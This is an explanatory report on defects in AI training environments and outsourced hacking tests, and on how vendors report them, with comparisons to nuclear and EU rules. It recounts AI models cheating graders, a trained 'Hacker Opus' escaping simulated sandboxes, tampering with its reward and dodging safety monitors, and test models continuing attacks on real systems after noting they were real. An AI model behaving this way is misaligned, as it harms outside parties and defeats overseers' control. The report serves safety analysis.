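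Even a careful reviewer can make this mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, and the monitor flags 80 of them along with 90 sound ones. More than half of the alarms are false, so a reviewer soon gets used to dismissing them. If reviewers also dismiss a quarter of the correct alarms, 20 faulty environments go back into training, in addition to the 20 that the monitor missed. A second person could check all 110 dismissed alarms in about 55 hours, at half an hour each.

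Anthropic has decided to tighten the criteria for dismissing an alarm and to work with the environments' owners to make the monitors more precise. The owners know best how an environment is supposed to work, but they may also want it back in training. If the environment was bought, the person who understands the grader may be an engineer at the vendor, who has a commercial reason to call the alarm false.

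### The triangle with two answers

Sometimes a model's reasoning shows that a label is wrong. Before releasing Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had another model summarise several hundred thousand records from Opus 4.6's training and look for anything worrying. It found what the system card calls "answer thrashing", in which Opus 4.6 wavers between two answers and seems distressed about it.

In the published example, the task is to find the area of a triangle. The correct answer is 24 square centimetres, but the label was wrong and training had rewarded the model for answering 48. The model repeatedly calculates 24 but writes 48. It writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and later suggests that a demon has possessed it. Finally, it shows a calculation that ends in 24 but gives 48 as its answer. Anthropic's researchers found that a signal for "48" was already active inside the model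 while it was reading the question, which suggests that it had memorised the wrong answer.

The system card does not give the source of the label, which could have been a vendor, an employee or a public collection of problems. It is also unclear whether anyone checked other labels from the same source. Anthropic often saw this wavering on problems with wrong labels, so searching for it would produce a useful list of labels to check. The method works only if the model can get the right answer by itself, which is more likely in school geometry than in tax law.

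In other records, Opus 4.6 came close to reporting a defect. Asked to prove a theorem, it noted in its reasoning that the statement was false. In another task, it found that the database it was supposed to use was practically empty. Both times, its reasoning then included the possibility that it was being tested. A developer could let the model answer "this task is broken", much as labellers could have a button for reporting a rule that gives the wrong result. The drop in cheating on impossible tasks from 50 to 23 per cent suggests that this kind of invitation has some effect. But the model might start to call every difficult task broken if such answers were rewarded, so a person would need to confirm each report first.

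### Training a model on 80 faulty environments

To find out how much harm faulty environments can do, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real ones. In some, monitoring had caught a model cheating during at least one actual training run, and in the others a quality review had found that cheating was possible. The researchers named their trained model, which was in the same class as Claude Opus, "Hacker Opus".

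The researchers then put Hacker Opus into simulated situations, some of which resembled recent security incidents at AI developers. Another language model simulated the computer systems, so no real systems were at risk. Hacker Opus tended to break out of its simulated sandbox, the closed-off area where it was supposed to work, and to attack simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and other companies. It was willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

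The researchers also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model before its training on the 80 environments and on several of Anthropic's public models. According to Anthropic, none misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that the extra training caused the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the faults in the environments were responsible. Testing that would take a model trained for just as long on repaired versions of the same environments. Anthropic's summary mentions no such model, although *Shallow Beliefs* used one in its smaller experiment. A normal training run would also contain a much lower share of faulty environments, so Hacker Opus shows what can happen in a bad case, not what would happen if 10 per cent of the environments were faulty.

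The misbehaviour was largely confined to tasks that the model expected someone to grade. Astral Codex Ten recounts that Hacker Opus was no worse than the ordinary Opus when a task didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot and refused to escape to the open internet when someone urged it to. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

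Earlier work had pointed to a wider effect. *Avalon-M1* cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which learning to cheat in real coding environments led a model to commit sabotage and pretend to share its developer's aims. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Hacker Opus may have seen cheating as part of getting through its training, and so had no reason to see itself as a villain elsewhere. If that were the whole explanation, a developer might prevent the damage by teaching the model that such cheating is acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* tested a similar approach with about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not protect the model. The explanation could still be partly right, because beliefs that a model picks up from documents may be weaker than the ones it forms in training.

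If the effect is confined to graded tasks, safety staff may find it hard to detect in a finished model. Hacker Opus would have passed a test of ordinary conversations. Staff who knew that a model had trained on exploitable graders would know to test it with a visible grader, which is a good reason to tell them about such defects even after the environment is fixed.

Anthropic considers faulty environments a disproportionately large cause of misbehaviour, but not the only one. It suspected that they had contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July 2026, which occurred in outside tests. However, it later found no single cause in training for the biased reasoning in the most serious of them. Developers also cannot rely on screening alone, since research in 2026 found that harmful training data can pass it.

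### A proposal for auditors at Chinese developers

Chinese developers have similar problems and fewer people working on them. On 14 November 2026, two organisers of a Chinese AI safety community proposed placing auditors inside these companies to find and repair faulty environments from domestic data vendors. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate that each of the main developers has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They conclude from conversations with employees that project leaders want senior researchers to work on making models more capable, and that most people consider a slower development cycle too expensive.

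The auditors would work alongside each company's safety department and publish regular reports for vendors and other researchers on how models exploit environments. CMLKevin and Sun describe themselves as a young team looking for donations and research partners. They say they are on good terms with several developers, whose employees often take their courses, but no developer has publicly accepted the plan.

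CMLKevin and Sun's main example is Xiaomi, which released the training environments for its model MiMo-V2.6. They report that two thirds of these environments leaked information through the record of changes to the code. *Avalon-M1* also reports finding reference solutions inside a MiMo coding environment. Yet Xiaomi had made a serious effort to prevent this. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its paper on the model, describes a "hack agent", an AI that looked for ways to cheat and found many that Xiaomi's staff had not seen in training. The staff closed these gaps and reran the agent until it could no longer cheat in any environment. The public versions may differ from the ones that Xiaomi trained on. If they don't, the agent missed leaks that outsiders later found, which would be a strong argument for having a second team check the environments.

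Under the proposal, the people who find defects would work next to the safety staff, which none of the vendors' labellers in the earlier cases did. They could then escalate a defect within minutes, but finding defects would still be slow if they worked by hand. Five auditors each checking two tasks a day would get through about 2,500 a year. According to Kourabi and Patel, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks for a single model, V3.2. Checking them all would take the team almost ten years, so the auditors would have to concentrate on the software that many tasks share, or on tasks where a model's score had risen suspiciously fast.

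Auditors would also depend on the companies they were auditing. A developer could refuse them access to its most valuable environments or forbid them to publish their findings. Vendors might also object, because a public report that names a faulty product could cost them sales. Such reports could be useful well beyond China, since ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies that sell data to Chinese developers. If an auditor in Beijing found a fault in an environment that an American developer had also bought, the developer might learn of it from the published report before the vendor told them.

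## One misconfigured test environment and four AI developers

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that a test environment run by Irregular, an Israeli security company, was open to the internet when it should have been sealed. Anthropic told Irregular, which two days later told OpenAI, another user of the environment. Meta was also affected, and in September Google announced that it had been too. Models from all four developers had acted on outside organisations' computer systems during exercises that were supposed to be closed.

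The companies have published most of the dates, so it is possible to count much of the delay in days.

### What Irregular was testing

Before they release a model, developers want to know how much it could help a hacker. Irregular gives the model an exercise called capture the flag, in which it must find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. The developers switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure what the model can do without them. The sealed network is then the main protection for everyone else. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on this one protection.

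The environment had two defects. Its internet connection was open, and in one scenario the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions also told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, so it mostly assumed that the real systems it came across were part of the exercise. Anthropic counted six runs, across three scenarios, in which Claude got into systems belonging to three outside organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, so neither would have raised a warning.

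OpenAI (2026) described a test in which its model also mistook a real website for the fictional target. Meta said its own incident was similar to those at other companies. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular's reply that this was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had already disclosed.

### From the first incident to the public reports

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since the previous event |
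|---|---|---|
| April, day unknown | Earliest incidents that Anthropic knew of in July | – |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a different incident | 82 to 111 days |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts a review and stops its hacking tests | 2 days |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents | 1 day |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the affected organisations | 3 days |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI | 2 days |
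| 30 July | Anthropic goes public | 1 day |
| 4 August | OpenAI goes public | 5 days |
| 5 August | Meta goes public | 1 day |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own report | 9 days |
| Mid-September | Google goes public | About 5 weeks |

Meta's date comes from a letter by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), which questions Meta's safeguards and its real-time monitoring.

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irregular had no part in that incident, but the announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a test that should have been closed. Anthropic found suspicious records on the first day of its search.

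Based on these dates, Anthropic's discovery time was between 85 and 114 days. Its relay time was zero, because its own staff noticed the fault first. OpenAI's relay time was five days, counted from Anthropic's findings on 24 July. The information was with Anthropic for three of those days, over a weekend, and with Irregular for the other two.

Anthropic stopped its own tests on 23 July, but Irregular did not hear of the fault until the 27th. During those four days, other customers' models could have been working in the open environment. Irregular typically completes a set of tests in two to three days, so it could have run a whole set in that time. Nobody has reported that this happened. Anthropic had a good reason to check its findings before it accused a partner of a mistake, but it could easily have called on the first day to say that something looked wrong.

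Escalation time is harder to establish. Anthropic halted its hacking tests within a day, so the news must have reached someone with the authority to halt them, but the company has not said which team that was. OpenAI has not said who received Irregular's message. It later promised clearer processes for notification and escalation, so it was evidently dissatisfied with its existing ones.

### Why neither company noticed

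Anthropic wrote instructions that ruled out internet access, but the machines Irregular supplied had it. Each company could check its own part and find nothing unusual. Anthropic attributed the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

An open connection was not obviously a mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it is less realistic. Settings also vary between experiments, so a person could recognise the fault only if they knew what the two companies had agreed for that test. Surge's list of websites had a similar weakness, because Surge had written it and Anthropic had never seen it.

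Irregular was also working fast. Before a model's release, it runs at least thousands of simulations, usually within 48 to 72 hours. If a set contained 3,000 runs and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, reading them would take 500 hours, which would require 21 reviewers working three eight-hour days. Omer Nevo, one of Irregular's founders, said in an interview for Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* that the company had a total staff of 50. Ten minutes is also a short time to review a run, since the runs in which Claude reached outside systems each took between 10 and 34 hours.

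By Irregular's count, the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a set of 2,000 runs would have at most an 18 per cent chance of containing one. A reviewer who read every line looking for a break-in would therefore have found none in most sets of tests.

Irregular adds that ordinary security software is little help, because a log of a hacking test is full of suspicious activity by design. Anthropic's later experiments support this. The filters from its public models flagged more than 40 per cent of the steps in the records of each of the three incidents, including many from before the model had reached the internet. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning missed the most serious incident because the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which look for attempts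 to leave the environment and for unexpected internet access, reliably caught the incidents.

### What a sample of transcripts can find

Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live. For most, it ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards. It does not give the size of the sample, but the odds are poor for any small one. If reviewers check a random share f of all runs, and k runs are affected, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about

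1 − (1 − f)^k

Anthropic's search in July covered 141,006 runs, six of them affected.

| Share of runs checked | Number of runs | Chance of including an affected run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% |
| 5% | 7,050 | 26% |
| 20% | 28,201 | 74% |
| 39% | About 55,000 | 95% |

A reviewer who checked a 5 per cent sample and recognised only half the affected runs they saw would catch the problem 14 per cent of the time.

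The open connection would have been much easier to find than the break-ins. A misconfigured machine can reach the internet in every run, whatever the model does. Nobody has published how many runs had the open connection, but suppose it was 1,000 of the 141,006. A reviewer who picked 500 runs at random and checked only whether the machine could load an outside web page would have had a 97 per cent chance of finding the fault. Checking each machine once before its test would have been better still, and Anthropic lists this first among the measures that could have revealed the problem sooner.

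Irregular's defence and its critics' main complaint can both be true. As Irregular says, a rare real break-in is hard to find among thousands of simulated ones. But it had to look for one only because nobody had checked the connection. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called such a check a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

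In all four runs of the scenario with the shared name, Claude Opus 4.7 noted in its reasoning that the target was a real company's system, then carried on. An unreleased research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. No one was reading the transcripts during the runs, and the models' notes went unnoticed until July.

### The January run

Anthropic's search in July missed a set of transcripts, which its staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The tests in this set had also had internet access. One of them, from January 2026, contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outside system.

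Anthropic says only that the same partner built all four evaluations. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* names the partner as Irregular. That brings the total to seven runs and puts the start of the problem about three months earlier. If the fault in January was the same one, it went unnoticed for 174 to 204 days before Anthropic found it on 24 July. The January run itself went undiscovered for six to eight months.

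The model had accidentally put its own target out of reach, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to abort the task eight times in all. The attempts failed, and it looked for other ways to finish. An alert for repeated attempts to quit could have led someone to read this transcript in January. That person might have seen only a broken exercise, but they would have had a reason to check the machine and possibly its connection.

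Anthropic blamed the gap in its first search on the volume of transcripts and its wish to disclose quickly. It had used an AI agent to find the relevant records. After the fourth incident, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

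The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that companies have a duty to report incidents only once they know of them, and that finding out was expensive in this case. Few developers could afford a search on that scale. Much of the expense came from reconstructing afterwards which tests had been connected. Saving each machine's network settings with its transcript would have reduced most of the search to a simple query.

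### How the news reached other customers

A vendor's customers are often competitors, and they may not know who the other customers are or which environments they use. The vendor, Irregular, did know, and it told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular informed the affected developers in late July. By that account, Meta went public within about nine days of being told, and Google after about seven weeks.

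Two days is quick, but Irregular had little to gain from waiting. Anthropic already knew about the fault and published its findings, which named Irregular, on 30 July. If Irregular had said nothing, OpenAI would have read about the problem one day later. The case doesn't show what a vendor would do if it found such a fault itself and no customer knew.

Developers can also learn of incidents from what their competitors publish. This worked well in July, when Anthropic was searching its own records two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. But it depends on developers being willing to publish. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* mentioned an earlier incident involving OpenAI's agents and a German-language wiki, which OpenAI had not disclosed until Reuters made it public.

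A vendor that passes on every warning makes each customer's checks more useful to the rest. Suppose four developers each have six affected runs and each review a random 5 per cent of their own transcripts. Each developer has a 26 per cent chance of coming across the problem, but the chance that at least one of them does is 71 per cent. If the vendor tells the others at once, all four benefit, provided the fault is in something they share, as it was here, rather than in one developer's own instructions.

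Confidentiality need not prevent a first warning. The vendor has to tell its other customers which environment was faulty, what was wrong with it and when, and none of that reveals whose model was in it. Details of what a model did are more sensitive. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how they will share transcripts and similar evidence. That makes sense, because two competitors and a vendor are unlikely to agree on this quickly during an incident.

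### A faster alarm in Britain

OpenAI received a second warning the same week. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had been running its own hacking exercise and had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July, some of the models went beyond the exercise and acted on real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they took 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

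On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team began reading the model's activity within minutes, and within an hour AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August.

| Tests | Discovery time | Relay time | Escalation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, Anthropic's models | 85 to 114 days, or 174 to 204 counting from January | 0 | Unknown |
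| Irregular, OpenAI's models | Unknown | 5 days, 2 of them at Irregular | Unknown |
| AISI, OpenAI's model | 3 days at most | 6 days | Unknown |

AISI noticed its problem far sooner than Irregular's customers noticed theirs, but took longer to report it. It had to review all 122 runs, and because OpenAI's model was in only one of the ten, AISI may not have realised at first that OpenAI was affected. Even so, OpenAI knew within nine days of the start of the exercise.

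AISI discovered the behaviour faster partly because it was more frequent. Its models overstepped in 8 per cent of runs, compared with well under 0.01 per cent in the tests that Anthropic searched. AISI's general security monitoring, which covered traffic leaving its research systems, also helped. AISI acknowledges that the alarm came after the fact, from a system not designed to monitor evaluations, and that a purpose-built monitor could have blocked the behaviour earlier. It had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

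AISI's exercise also had a more familiar defect, a mistake in the instructions that in some runs led the model to believe the task could not be solved within the rules. Impossible tasks had made Opus 4.6 more likely to cheat in Anthropic's coding tests, and AISI suspects a similar effect here. That can't fully explain the behaviour, since some models overstepped even when they had everything they needed.

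### A configuration fault becomes a safety finding

On 30 July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developer intends). It argued that the models had believed they were in a simulation because they kept writing that they were. A reader of that report could have concluded that the right response was to close the connection and improve the vendor's checklists.

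Anthropic withdrew that judgement on 9 September, 41 days later. Its researchers had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but continued much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said.

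The British case took longer to produce a similar result. In October, 87 days after the alarm about data transfers, AISI and Anthropic published further reviews. According to Kumari's summary of them in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 often continued even after being told that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test.

Someone could easily have repaired both faults and closed the tickets, as happened with the ten heart-medicine ratings. Irregular could have sealed the environment, rerun the tests and delivered the valid scores the developers had ordered. But the developers would not have learned how their models behave when a supposedly sealed environment is open. When a safety test has a fault, safety staff therefore need the transcripts as well as notice of the repair.

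### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular has been less open with the public than with its customers. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked the company on 7 August whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that they could not give further details. A week later Irregular wrote that it had timed its report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented. If Constantin is right that Google heard in late July, the statement was wrong, though later in the report Irregular wrote of giving "some of the relevant parties" time to finish their disclosures.

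In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that the report contains no dates, names nobody responsible for the fixes and gives outsiders no way to verify them. The Record noted that the report doesn't give the total number of incidents. Woodward also found that the report gives three different explanations for the shared name: an oversight, a website too obscure to find, and the possibility that new websites appear after a test has been designed. These call for different remedies, since checking names again before each test would help only if the website was newer than the scenario.

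Woodward most sharply criticized Irregular's claim that all the disclosures refer to one underlying issue from a single scenario. He said a shared cause does not make several incidents into one. Anthropic's account supports him, because its first three incidents came from three different scenarios. The shared name explains only one of the three, although that one accounts for four of the six runs. The open connection was evidently a problem beyond the scenario that Irregular's report focuses on.

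The Record is less fair when it writes that Irregular did not say whether it had notified the outside organisations. The report states that Irregular made sure they were notified, but gives no date.

Irregular did not answer The Record's questions. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, commented on the incidents in November, in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He blamed human error and time pressure, and said that staff had not set up the isolation as intended for those tests. He said the fix was "actually very straightforward" and that the company had made it "during the same day where everything happened". He almost certainly did not mean the day of the first incident, which was in January. If he meant the day Irregular heard of the fault, the company fixed it within hours of learning about it, but the fault had gone undiscovered for about half a year.

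Nevo told Globes that Irregular had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had become stronger. He has an interest in saying so, but none of the four developers has announced that it is leaving. If his account is accurate, it sets an encouraging precedent for vendors that are afraid to report a fault, although Irregular had little choice about whether its customers found out.

METR's investigation could answer some of the open questions. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* makes clear that the report covers AI's role in the company's research and is separate from the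 work on the incidents. By early December, METR had apparently not published its findings on the incidents.

### New rules for outside testers

Irregular reportedly responded by cutting off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a better way to contain them. It also plans to document the set-up of each exercise with its customers, review more of the models' activity by hand and publish a white paper on good practice.

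Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside organisations and had resumed them by 31 August under new rules. It follows these rules itself and has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to them. A company-wide security effort that began in April, separate from the freeze on its training environments, had failed to cover evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

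Under the rules, a test environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. The tester first has the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision, and confirms that the exercise has a solution. The instructions must state what is off limits as an order. They should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second statement becomes false and may mislead the model if someone has misconfigured the network. During the test, a monitor that has been given the limits checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model crosses a limit, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

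Checking the network each time would probably have exposed Irregular's fault in January, before the first run. The other rules are useful if that check fails. Confirming that an exercise has a solution might have helped at AISI, but not in the January run, because the model made the task impossible after the run had started. A working way to quit would have been more useful in that run.

Following the rules takes time, which was already short. If the preliminary checks take a day and the developer still wants results within 72 hours, the tester has a third less time for the test. Anthropic's rules include nothing about longer deadlines. A developer that wants its testers to follow the rules carefully may have to order the tests earlier or delay a release.

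The practices Anthropic lists are mainly meant to prevent faults or catch them during a test. None sets a deadline for telling Anthropic about a fault the tester discovers later, or requires the tester to warn its other customers. SC Media's October commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes putting such later notice into the contract.

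## Rules that oblige suppliers to report defects

Since the 1970s, a federal regulation called 10 CFR Part 21 has set deadlines for suppliers to American nuclear plants to report faults. Anthropic's rules for outside testers have no such deadlines. The regulation also covers a supplier that finds a fault but can't tell how much it matters, which is the usual position of a labelling vendor.

### The nuclear rule

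The US regulation *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (eCFR, 1977, text as of June 2026) applies to companies that build, own or operate licensed nuclear facilities, and to companies doing business in the United States that supply them with "basic components". In a power plant, these are the parts needed to contain the reactor's coolant, shut the reactor down safely, or prevent or limit an accident that could expose people off site to radiation. Related design, inspection, testing and consulting also count, so a laboratory that only tests valves can have the same duties as the factory that makes them.

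Under the regulation, a deviation is any departure from the technical requirements in the purchase contract. That may include a pump in the wrong shade of grey. A deviation counts as a defect if an evaluation shows that it could create a substantial safety hazard, meaning a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the protection of the public. For example, a pump that might not start in an emergency has a defect. Only defects, and breaches of nuclear law that involve a similar hazard, have to be reported to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

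The supplier has 60 days to evaluate a deviation. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report by then, stating when it will finish. Once an evaluation confirms a defect, the supplier has five working days to inform a director or responsible officer. That person has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report. The report covers where else the component is in use and what advice the supplier is giving purchasers. Nobody has to report a defect if they know the NRC has already received written notice of it.

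If a supplier concludes that it can't do the evaluation, for example because it doesn't know what else in the plant depends on its part, it must tell its purchasers within five working days. The purchasers then take over the evaluation.

Purchase documents for basic components must state that Part 21 applies. A supplier that buys such components from another company must include the same statement, so the duty passes down the supply chain. Suppliers must keep their evaluations for five years, even when the deviation turned out to be harmless, and their lists of purchasers for ten. The NRC can inspect these records. Directors and officers who knowingly fail to notify the NRC face civil penalties, and wilful violations can be crimes.

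Ordinary catalogue goods are exempt from the reporting duty. A plant can use one as a basic component only after someone has tested and approved it for that purpose, and that party then becomes responsible for reporting its defects. A developer that trains on a free public collection of environments is in a similar position, since no vendor has a duty to warn it of defects.

Part 21 may change again. HPS (2026), a society of radiation safety professionals, lists it among the rules affected by the NRC's planned licensing reform for small reactors.

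### A faulty relay, day by day

In a hypothetical example, a supplier makes relays that start a plant's emergency cooling pump. On a Monday, a technician notices that relays from one batch close too slowly when they are hot. The quality department completes a written record of the problem on Thursday. The table shows the latest dates the regulation allows, assuming no public holidays.

| Day | If the supplier can judge the hazard | If it can't |
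|---|---|---|
| 0 | The technician notices the fault | The technician notices the fault |
| 3 | The quality department completes the record, and the 60 days begin | The same |
| 10 | Evaluation continues | The supplier concludes that it can't evaluate the fault |
| 17 | Evaluation continues | Purchasers must know |
| 63 | The evaluation or an interim report is due | – |
| 70 | A responsible officer must know | – |
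| 72 | The NRC must know | – |
| 100 | The written report is due | – |

The 60 days run from "discovery", which the regulation defines as the completion of the first document that identifies the deviation, so the three days before that don't count. If the technician's supervisor had forgotten about the relays for a month, the supplier could still have met every deadline. Under a similar rule, a labeller's complaint in a chat group wouldn't start the deadline until someone wrote it up.

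Purchasers hear soonest from a supplier that quickly admits it can't judge the fault. If the supplier takes the full 60 days to reach that conclusion, purchasers might not hear until day 70. If the supplier evaluates the fault itself, the regulation sets no deadline for telling purchasers, although the supplier's report to the NRC must mention any advice it gives them.

These deadlines would be too slow for training data. In the earlier heart medicine example, the vendor's reviewer found the bad ratings on day 9 and the developer began training on day 14. If the vendor had immediately written up the fault and concluded that it couldn't judge the danger, it would have had until day 16 to tell the developer. If it had done its own evaluation, it would have had until day 69, by which time the safety staff had traced the fault themselves.

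### What EU law requires of data suppliers

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of Part 21 for training data, but two of its articles come close. Article 10 covers the data used to develop high-risk AI systems. Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must manage how they collect and prepare the data, including annotation and labelling. They must look for biases and gaps that would prevent them from complying with the Act. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

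Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies models, tools, services, components or processes for that system must make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. It doesn't have to include a deadline for reporting defects, but a provider could reasonably argue for one on the grounds that it can't keep its data as free of errors as possible unless its vendor reports the errors it finds.

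Article 25 may not cover labelling. It applies to services "used or integrated in" a high-risk system, and labelling happens before the system exists. A think tank report, CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), interprets the article as covering suppliers of inputs to high-risk systems. Even on that broad reading, the required agreement is between the provider and its direct supplier. A hospital software company that builds a high-risk system on a bought language model needs an agreement with the model's developer, but the article doesn't clearly extend to the vendor that labelled the developer's data.

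The article contains one explicit duty to report faults. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must generally tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it has clearly ruled out such a use. This duty covers finished systems, not the data used to develop them.

High-risk systems include many used in hiring, lending and education, and those that serve as safety components in products such as medical devices. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU if they sell there, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A general chatbot isn't automatically a high-risk system, so most of the labelling for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini probably falls outside both articles.

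Cars are largely outside them as well, because the Act leaves vehicles to separate legislation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, expects those laws to eventually adopt requirements matching Articles 8 to 15. These would include data governance, but not the written agreements with suppliers. Car makers' annotation firms could therefore face stricter demands on their labels without a duty to share what they know about faults.

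The same amendment postponed both articles, which were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

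The amendment also introduced fines for breaching the duty to have a written agreement. These apply to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator doesn't include a company that only supplies data. The developer may therefore be the only party that can be fined. This gives it a reason to demand information, but the vendor has little reason of its own to volunteer any.

The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. A standard clause on defects would help small developers most, since they have less power than Google or Meta to dictate terms to a vendor.

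### Codes and guidance

The EU also has a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page, two chapters are for all such developers and the third, on safety and security, is only for the few that make the most advanced models. Labelling vendors don't sign the code, so it can't oblige them to report anything. A developer would have to pass any reporting duty on to them by contract.

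The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, does set deadlines for developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office. They depend on the harm to which the model contributed:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
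| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. The developer doesn't have to report a wrong label that nobody has linked to harm, but after an incident it has to analyse the root cause and preserve what it knows about the chain of events. Samwald and colleagues note that this information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before an incident comes to light. If the vendor kept no record of instructions or batches, the developer may be unable to complete the analysis.

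Developers that sign the chapter also agree to tell users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. Labellers could count as third parties. The chapter does not require developers to accept reports of defects through the same channels, but they could do so with little effort.

American guidance is voluntary too. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that organisations plan for failures in third-party data. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests asking vendors to report serious incidents arising from their data.

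Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and campaign groups, has written guidance specifically on labelling. Its five guidelines, listed in *Feedback on PAI’s Guidelines and Resources*, include running a pilot, giving workers verified instructions and communicating clearly and regularly. *Data Enrichment Guidelines* (2022) recommends running the pilot with people like those who will do the main task, to test whether the instructions are clear. IBM's small internal group would not fully meet this recommendation, because its members were more experienced than the vendor's labellers and were paid on a different basis.

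Partnership on AI's *Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024) turns this advice into questions for vendors, such as whether they can pilot a project with some of their workers before expanding it. Partnership on AI introduced the guidance in *Protecting AI's Essential Workers* as a draft for public comment. A good pilot would probably have shown that the term "relevant" pedestrians was undefined in the car industry example. It is less likely to catch faults that appear later, such as those caused by a change in the instructions or by a labeller who starts copying from a chatbot in the third month. To learn of those, the developer depends on what its contract requires the vendor to report.

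### A right to learn about past tests

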